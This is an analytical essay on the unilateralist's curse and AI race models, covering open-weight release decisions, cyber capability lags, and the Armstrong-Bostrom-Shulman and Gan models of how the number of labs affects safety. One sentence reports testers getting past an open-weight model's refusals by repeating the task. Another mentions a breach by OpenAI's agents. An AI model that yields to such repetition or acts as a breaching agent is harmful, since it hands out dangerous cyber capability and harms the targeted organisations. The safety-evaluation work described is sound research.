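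*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that if identical agents with the same goals can't communicate, the best strategy they could all adopt is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. Such agents would therefore need no enforcement to keep to that strategy. AI developers aren't identical and don't share the same goals, so the result probably doesn't extend to them.

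The historical objection is harder to answer. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if people had always followed the principle of conformity, since dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed brought about much of what we now call progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have disagreed. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing.

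*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler to the list and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) likewise suggests that people's instinct to conform may already cancel out the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, an effect that would be less useful now that scientists win prizes for originality. The 2013 draft adds that humanity may have been lucky, because its pursuit of science was in effect a single gamble that happened to pay off. This reply is a weak reason to change course, because it could explain away almost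 any record of success.

Readers gave a better reply in comments on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, arguing that the famous cases don't fit the model. For example, Galileo and the Church disagreed about what was good, as well as about the facts. Another reader suggested that new technologies increasingly have global effects that nobody can reverse. History is a poor guide to such actions because society survived its past mistakes and could learn from them. The historical objection is therefore a strong argument against habitual conformity but a much weaker one against caution over a few irreversible decisions.

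### How well AI releases fit

Whether a developer can undo a release depends on how it makes the model available. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, cut off abusers, improve safeguards or withdraw it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. It can do none of this to a copy that somebody has downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible where models have dangerous capabilities. The institute's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, by repeating the task a few times.

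The curse therefore applies most directly to open-weight releases, because one developer's decision gives the capability to everyone. A developer can shut off access to a hosted model, but harm may occur before anyone notices it, and rivals can train their own models on the hosted model's answers.

Developers' judgements are only partly independent. They can read each other's published test results, and the same outside organisations test several companies' models, so some of their errors probably overlap. They can also see what others have released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the tests OpenAI ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, and other leading open-weight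 models did about as well. A developer in that position can reasonably conclude that its release adds little danger. But once the most optimistic developer has released its model, every other developer can make this argument, so the first release decision matters far more than later ones.

Developers also don't judge purely for the common good, because a release brings them customers. Bostrom and colleagues treat such bias as a separate problem, since it can mislead even a lone agent, but it makes the curse worse. If commercial interest inflates each of five developers' estimates by 0.5, the chance that at least one of them makes a release worth −1 rises from 58 to 84 per cent.

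### Whether one firm's restraint holds

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai limited its new model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was delaying the release of the weights while it finished safety work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model in cybersecurity on 16 October, so the delay lasted about two months at most. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

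Z.ai's restraint shows that followers don't always release as soon as they can. It came while some American laboratories were slowing their own releases over security risks. Axios describes Chinese laboratories as pushing ahead with cyber skills meanwhile. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a test of building attacks.

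Leading developers can match one another even faster. AISI counts Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed. If either company had withheld its model, the other's jump would still have come that month.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
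|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as closed models from February. It did worse on long simulated attacks, matching a model from November 2025, though AISI considers this evidence weaker because it ran fewer of these tests. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

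The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that they hadn't yet done so, since six to seven months before GLM-5.3 appeared in August is January or February, before either April model.

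The lag in the table might also understate the time a developer gains by fully withholding a model, unless somebody steals it. Followers can train on a hosted model's answers, but they can't do this with a model that nobody outside the company can use.

Even when restraint delays others, it may delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that holds back a model useful for both attack and defence. Skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute, which they may build, buy, steal or get from another developer's release. The baseline assumes that attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. On those assumptions, 61 per cent of the skilled attackers would have a substitute after a year of restriction, but only 50 per cent of the defenders.

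This doesn't show that developers should release such models. Low-skilled attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so an open release gives them the full capability at once, and nobody can recall the copies. Commey finds that each of his four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions.

Withholding a model can also do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, but that keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate power. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. The curse's focus on harmful actions can obscure the fact that an additional developer does some good by releasing a useful model when the others are too cautious.

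In Commey's model, having more developers also shortens the wait for a substitute when one developer holds back, because the rates of independent routes to a substitute add up, as developers' hazard rates do. If five rivals each have a 0.19 yearly rate of releasing a substitute, any one of them would take more than five years on average, but their combined rate is 0.95 and the expected wait for the first release is 12.6 months. A sixth rival with the same rate cuts the wait to 10.5 months, or by less if the rivals tend to release at similar times.

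A developer can use the wait to give defenders the model first, as Z.ai did when it limited GLM-5.3 to security partners. This helps only if the defenders use it before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, defenders would use the model in time in 45 per cent of cases with a two-month head start and 74 per cent with a six-month one.

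## The race-to-the-precipice model

The unilateralist's curse comes from honest mistakes about danger, but developers in a race can judge the danger correctly and accept it anyway, because a careful developer may lose to a less careful one. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure, which later researchers have often extended. In the model, an extra team usually raises the risk of disaster, but under some conditions it makes no difference, and under a few it lowers the risk.

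### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

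A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 0.5, a weak team that does so can beat a careful strong one. If µ is 4, the strongest possible team starts four points ahead of the weakest, so skipping precautions decides the race less often.

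Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If both take full precautions, the stronger team wins, but the weaker one can overtake it by cutting its safety below 0.7. The stronger team can respond by cutting its own safety a little, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium at which these cuts stop.

### When no team knows any capability

In the simplest case, teams know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own. A team can know its staff and budget but not its capability, because it may not know how hard AI is to build. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety s and each wins with probability 1/n.

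To find the equilibrium, consider one team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range µ wide, so that is the chance that it was trailing the best rival by less than ε. The number of rivals makes no difference to this.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected benefit of cutting safety is therefore ε × es/µ.
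3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en. When µ is en or more, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

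An extra rival doesn't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but it reduces what the team expects to lose, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose if its own AI would be dangerous. With e and µ both equal to 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 83 per cent for six.

The formula also implies that up to µ/e teams can race without risk. When µ is 4 and e is 0.5, eight teams all take full precautions, but adding a ninth raises the risk to 11 per cent.

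### When teams know more

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Balancing benefit against cost as before gives

s(x) = x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = en − e + 1

Weak teams take fewer precautions because they would rarely win and so have little to lose by taking risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency. The strongest team still wins because its score stays highest even after its extra precautions. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives a risk of 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

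If every team knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap ∆ between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − ∆, which then becomes its chance of building a successful AI. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most ∆/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at ∆/e, or at 1 if the gap is larger than e, and takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead. The average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e, and when µ is larger it is that amount plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

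| Enmity e | Capability range µ | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
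| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.7% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.0% | 27% |

When every team's capability is known, adding teams increases the danger because the top two tend to be closer in capability. With n teams, the average gap between them is µ/(n + 1). But a newcomer changes the leader's safety only if it ranks in the top two, and a sixth team has a one-in-three chance of doing so.

### When a larger field is safer

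Five teams are safer than two in one case in the table, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is 4. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks then, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

But a larger field also makes every team more willing to cut corners. A team cuts some corners if its capability is below 1.5 in a field of two, or below 3 in a field of five. The winner is therefore more likely to have cut some corners in a five-team race (24 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent with two teams), but it is usually strong enough to cut only a few. It runs a risk above 50 per cent in only 0.7 per cent of five-team races, compared with 3.5 per cent of two-team races.

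The advantage of a larger field is small and doesn't last as more teams join.

| Teams (e = 0.5, each knows only its own capability) | Risk at µ = 2 | Risk at µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 36% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 67% | 34% |

Even at µ = 4, going from four teams to five raises the risk, and ten teams are far more dangerous than two. Five teams are safer than two only when µ exceeds about 3.8 at this level of enmity, or about 7.3 at full enmity. The exception therefore applies when skill matters much more than risk-taking, and two teams are already fairly safe then.

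It also requires teams not to know how capable their rivals are. AI developers in 2026 can test one another's released models but not the ones still in training, so they are somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's. To the extent that they know everyone's, extra teams raise the risk in the model at any µ.

### How knowledge can raise the risk

In every row of the table, the risk is no higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know their own or everyone's. Two teams with µ at 2 and e at 1 take full precautions if neither knows any team's capability. The risk rises to 33 per cent if each learns its own capability, and to 42 per cent if both capabilities become public.

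A team that doesn't know its capability has an average chance of winning to protect, but a team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety. Public knowledge raises the risk when the top two teams are close, because both learn that a small cut in safety will decide the race. As µ grows, races in which every team is weak become very rare, but close races at the top remain fairly common. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, doubling µ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 4.7 to 1.2 per cent if teams know only their own capabilities, but only from 12 to 6.1 per cent if they know each other's.

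Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep it to themselves. They concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

The case for secrecy weakens if luck affects who wins the race. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the lower-scoring of two states win some of the time. Their decisiveness parameter, m, measures how reliably the higher score wins, and the original model is the limit in which it always wins. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because states that discover a large gap between them compete less, and states that discover a small gap gain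 little by cutting corners. Races in which states know no one's capabilities, including their own, remain at least as safe as races in which each state knows only its own.

Their historical examples show that a country can speed up either because it misjudges a rival's progress or because it learns of it. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed how close the two countries were in space technology, and the United States sped up its satellite programme.

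### The advice to merge

Armstrong and colleagues say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage groups to merge. A merger might also lower enmity, since former rivals would share a goal. Splitting a team would help only in rare conditions, and the new teams would have to forget each other's capabilities.

In the model, the last merger reduces risk by far the most. With e and µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent, and merging those two lowers it to zero. A lone team is safe because teams in the model give up precautions only to beat rivals, and full precautions always work. If a monopolist can misjudge whether its system is safe, some risk remains after the last merger, which the model does not measure.

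A merger in the model also removes a team without making the merged team stronger. Real mergers combine staff and computing, so it matters which teams merge. Suppose three teams with enmity of 1 have publicly known capabilities of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4. The leader's safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If the two followers merge and reach 1.9, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If instead the leader absorbs the weakest team and reaches 2.4, the risk falls to 10 per cent. Advice to merge is therefore sound when the merger widens the leader's margin, but can be harmful when it strengthens the second-place team.

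### Changing the assumptions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016, *AI & Society*) made their paper's practical lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how much the effect of extra teams depends on each one.

In the model, a single team wins the whole prize, whereas in reality several AI developers sell similar systems at once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied a promise to give away part of any enormous profits and showed that sharing the gains works like lower enmity. If every team pledges half its winnings to certain causes, and the teams regard money going to those causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk then falls from 50 to 20 per cent for two teams and from 80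 to 68 per cent for five.

Sharing the prize thus makes a race between any number of teams safer, but the difference in risk between two teams and five grows from 30 points to 48. A milder race allows more teams to compete without any risk, but each team beyond that number reduces safety more, because there is more safety to lose. Enmity would have to fall to 0.2 before all five teams took full precautions. A newcomer could also undo the arrangement, since the pledge Bova and colleagues describe takes effect only if every competitor has signed it.

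Adding teams has less effect on risk when luck helps decide the winner. Extending Emery-Xu and colleagues' two-state formula to n equally capable teams with enmity of 1 gives each team a safety level of n/((n − 1)m), up to a maximum of 1. If m = 3, a team that drops all its precautions is about 20 times as likely to win as a single equally capable rival with full precautions. The risk is then 33 per cent for two teams and 58 per cent for five, and it never exceeds 67 per cent however many teams join. In the original model, it approaches 100 per cent as teams are added.

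The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster matters more. If every team runs its own risk, more teams can mean both less care and more chances of failure. Suppose µ is 1, no team knows its own or any other team's capability, and one team's failure ruins everyone. At full enmity the teams choose the same safety as in the original model, but the total risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent for two teams and from 80 to over 99.9 per cent for five. At enmity of 0.5 the risk for five teams instead falls from 60 per cent to zero. A losing team then still benefits if disaster is avoided, and its own carelessness could cause one, so all five take full precautions.

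The answer also depends on how the teams' choices combine. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety replace part of the winner's influence on the outcome. Each state then has less control over the result, and both take less care. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also compares two ways of combining the competitors' safety levels. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a hazard common to the whole industry and likewise finds that more laboratories make each one race harder.

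Precautions in the model only slow a team down. In practice, the benefits of some precautions may make up for the delay, for example if customers prefer a reliable product. If full precautions slow a team by half a point instead of one, the effect is the same as doubling µ. With e and µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, this lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero for two teams, but only from 80 to 60 per cent for five. If precautions do not slow teams at all, the number of teams no longer matters, because no team has a reason to skip them. Research that makes precautions slow teams less therefore helps a small field first. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a related model of the trade-off between safety and performance, cautions that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

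Assuming that all developers have equal enmity hides how much it matters who joins. Suppose all capabilities are public and the runner-up, with enmity of 0.5, is 0.4 points behind the leader. The leader's safety is then 0.8. A newcomer 0.5 points behind with the same enmity changes nothing. If its enmity is 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.5 to stop the newcomer from gambling, even though the newcomer is only third. A newcomer that minds disaster less could do similar harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy facing an autocratic rival would take fewer precautions than one facing another democracy. Followers that are only moderately hostile are less of a problem. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, they don't deploy a risky technology until they have caught up with the leader.

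The model also takes the number of teams as given, although organisations choose whether to join. Suppose joining is free, outsiders have the same values as the teams, µ is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. At full enmity, an outsider gets nothing from a rival's success, so joining is always better than staying out. A sixth team would win one time in six with a safety level of one-sixth, so its expected payoff would be 1/36, and its arrival would lower each existing team's payoff from 1/25 to 1/36. At enmity of 0.5, entry stops at two teams. Both choose full safety, which gives an outsider an expected payoff of 0.5. If the outsider joined, all three teams would cut their safety to two-thirds and its payoff would fall to 0.44. Free entry is therefore most harmful where enmity is high.

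A regulator could keep the risk to at most 10 per cent, however many teams were racing, by holding every team to a safety level of at least 0.9. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce. *To regulate or not* (2019), a study of races with many rounds, finds that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety, and that team then wins. It concludes that larger groups need regulation in a wider range of conditions.

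Finally, teams in the model choose their safety once and can't respond to what others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a dangerous technology forward and can each stop for good at any time. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, so extra firms need not prevent a halt. Knowing what rivals do makes the race safer, whereas knowing how capable they are can make it more dangerous.

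The result depends on prompt detection and on trust. Both firms racing until disaster can be an equilibrium if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. Extra firms probably make both conditions harder to meet, since each has more rivals to watch and trust. Repeated dealings can also support narrower bargains. *The IAEA Solution* describes one in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep this bargain without outside enforcement.

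## Newer race models: what the number of firms does to speed and safety

Teams in the 2013 model give up speed when they take precautions, but they have no budget to divide between the two. Economists have since built models with limited resources, commercial prizes and rivals who respond to one another. Two of these models imply that an extra firm makes AI development more dangerous. Another implies that, once there are two firms, an extra one makes it less dangerous, because the model is built on different assumptions about what a newcomer adds to the danger. The rest include only two firms, so they don't directly show the effect of adding another.

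### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Safety spending lowers the chance that its AGI ends in "doom" but delays its arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. A likely reason is that a firm's safety spending matters only if the firm wins, which seldom happens in a crowded field.

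Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from reaching AGI changes from positive to negative. Firms still race when there are more than this number.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, doom is worth −1 to every firm, and the first AGI has a 60 per cent chance of ending in doom. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so every firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But a firm's expected payoff is −0.6 if a rival gets there first. With five equal firms, staying in the race is worth −0.52 on average and leaving is worth −0.6, as long as one departure doesn't change the risk, so all five stay. If a smaller field cut the chance of doom to 40 per cent, the winner's expected payoff would be 0.2. In this example, the critical number of firms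 is the one at which the chance of doom passes 50 per cent.

Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, saying that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because these relieve the pressure to neglect safety. These incentives could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. But an executive who believed his company was safer than its rivals would do the same, so this behaviour is weak evidence for the model.

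Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from its own success has something to protect and spends part of the extra resources on safety, while a firm that races only because others do has less reason to. Limiting access to chips could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms and raise it when there are few. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

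A new developer can lower the risk if it is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that its entry improves welfare under some conditions. A public project that later joined the race would lose this advantage.

### What a month of delay is worth

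Gan calculates how much each cause contributes to the pressure to race. In his model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing to use for making its models more capable. Safety research takes a fixed 5 per cent, and serving customers takes the rest. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. If none happens, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning it.

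Like *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan divides the danger equally between state hazard, which builds up every month a model is in use, and step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both.

Delay therefore gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each step, but it also leaves dangerous models in use for longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would raise the risk at every speed in Gan's calibration. In his baseline, one more month of delay at racing speed lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction of about 0.083 the value of a month, V, and reports it as 8.3 per cent.

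A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if V is above a certain hurdle. Let N be the number of laboratories and r the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they dislike waiting for their returns. Let κ (kappa) measure how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The hurdle follows in three steps:

1. If one laboratory delays by a month, industry hazard falls by only V/N, because that laboratory carries one Nth of the total.
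2. The delay costs it r, because its returns come later, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because its odds of winning the prize fall.
3. At equilibrium the benefit equals the cost. Multiplying both by N gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule that slowed every laboratory equally would have a hurdle of just r, because no laboratory would lose ground to a rival and the industry as a whole would take all of the hazard into account. The racing hurdle is higher by the hazard externality, (N − 1)r, plus business stealing, κ(N − 1)π. Business stealing adds nothing to the industry's total because some laboratory wins the prize whatever the speed.

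| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Value with three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% a month |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Business stealing | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% |

Racing laboratories therefore demand 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as a common rule would.

The effect of business stealing depends more on the hazard laboratories ignore than it appears to in the table. If each laboratory counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the hurdle would be r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75 per cent, and business stealing would account for 2.5 points of it instead of 7.5. The figure in the table is three times as large because ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the weight a laboratory gives to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

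For this reason, Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters depends on what he removes first. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule if he removes it first, but only 39 per cent if he removes the hazard externality first. The average is 65 per cent.

### Adding laboratories in Gan's model

Both extra parts of the hurdle grow with the number of laboratories. A newcomer reduces the share of the hazard that each laboratory takes into account, and it gives each laboratory another rival to take the prize from.

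| Laboratories | Hurdle | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A second laboratory adds 47 percentage points of risk, a third adds 22 and a fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing, but only because the other four already devote all their non-safety resources to capability research. Limiting entry therefore reduces risk much more when there are few laboratories than when there are many.

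None of these probabilities is a forecast. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project's example of full-speed development, and Gan fitted the model to it. He also assumed that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent hurdle at that speed, so the contest must account for the rest. Business stealing looks so important partly because Gan assumed such a fast race.

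At a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality accounts for more of it. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 per cent, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed, because laboratories would race faster than that even without a prize.

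The table is also based on the assumption that the industry's hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. In Gan's alternative, each laboratory has its own fixed hazard, so a newcomer adds to the total. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Laboratories race hardest when there are three. With more than three, they ease off slightly, because a prize of fixed size matters less as more laboratories have other business to protect.

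Total risk still rises with each added laboratory in every case Gan computed, from one laboratory to five. If a fourth laboratory joined and nobody changed speed, the risk would rise from 75 to 84 per cent, and the small slowdown offsets little of that increase. Gan notes that this is a numerical result and may not hold for every set of inputs.

### Restraint by one laboratory

If one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research to the common-rule level of 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Most of the fall comes from the laboratory's own restraint, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if its rivals had not reacted.

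Milder restraint is only slightly more effective. If one laboratory cuts its research to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if every laboratory accepts the same limit.

If one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a laboratory's business, where N is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. It must be worth more than three times the rest with three laboratories, eight times with four, and 15 times with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm's credible commitment to go slower will lead competitors to slow down too. If Gan's condition is roughly right, competitors become less likely to do so as the field grows.

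Requiring more safety work without restricting speed also has a limited effect. In Gan's model, when every laboratory must use 25 per cent of its computing for safety, racing laboratories take computing away from customers and raise capability research to the remaining 75 per cent. Risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common speed rule with the same safety share. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

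### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish every capability finding slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none of them can get ahead and the race ends. Each laboratory's research also advances the whole industry, so the laboratory bears the danger in the same proportion as it benefits from the earlier arrival. The hurdle falls to r regardless of the number of laboratories, and an extra developer does not change the pace.

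Real publication would fall short of this. If findings come out late, the laboratory that made them keeps a head start, and any research it holds back gives it a private reason to speed up. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan interprets the danger in his model as AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, so he leaves out misuse of the published findings by terrorists and criminals. Publication could therefore reduce the risk from racing while raising the risk of misuse, and we can't determine from the model which effect is larger.

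Other simplifications affect all of Gan's results. Each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole race and can't change it in response to the others. It ignores income from customers, though a real company might slow its research to serve more of them. The supply of computing grows at a fixed rate, and the model leaves out any danger after the race ends. If the full-speed race would last less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the assumed research share of 50 per cent. If κ stays at its baseline value in such a short race, they choose the maximum share of 95 per cent.

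### A model in which more firms take fewer risks

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about crowded fields. In his model, each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser limits help the firm compete for a prize, but a catastrophe happens if any firm's looseness exceeds an unknown critical level. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest firm's limits, so a newcomer with the same limits as everybody else adds none.

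A firm with stricter limits than its rivals gains by loosening them to match, because the firm with the loosest limits already determines the danger. All firms therefore end up with the same limits. If one firm then loosens its limits slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms. This is 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The firm's loss from a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of firms, because a firm that is wiped out loses its own future either way. Recklessness is therefore worst with two firms, provided that the firm most eager to win values the prize no more than it fears a catastrophe. A single firm has no rivals to beat and stays within the limits it knows to be safe.

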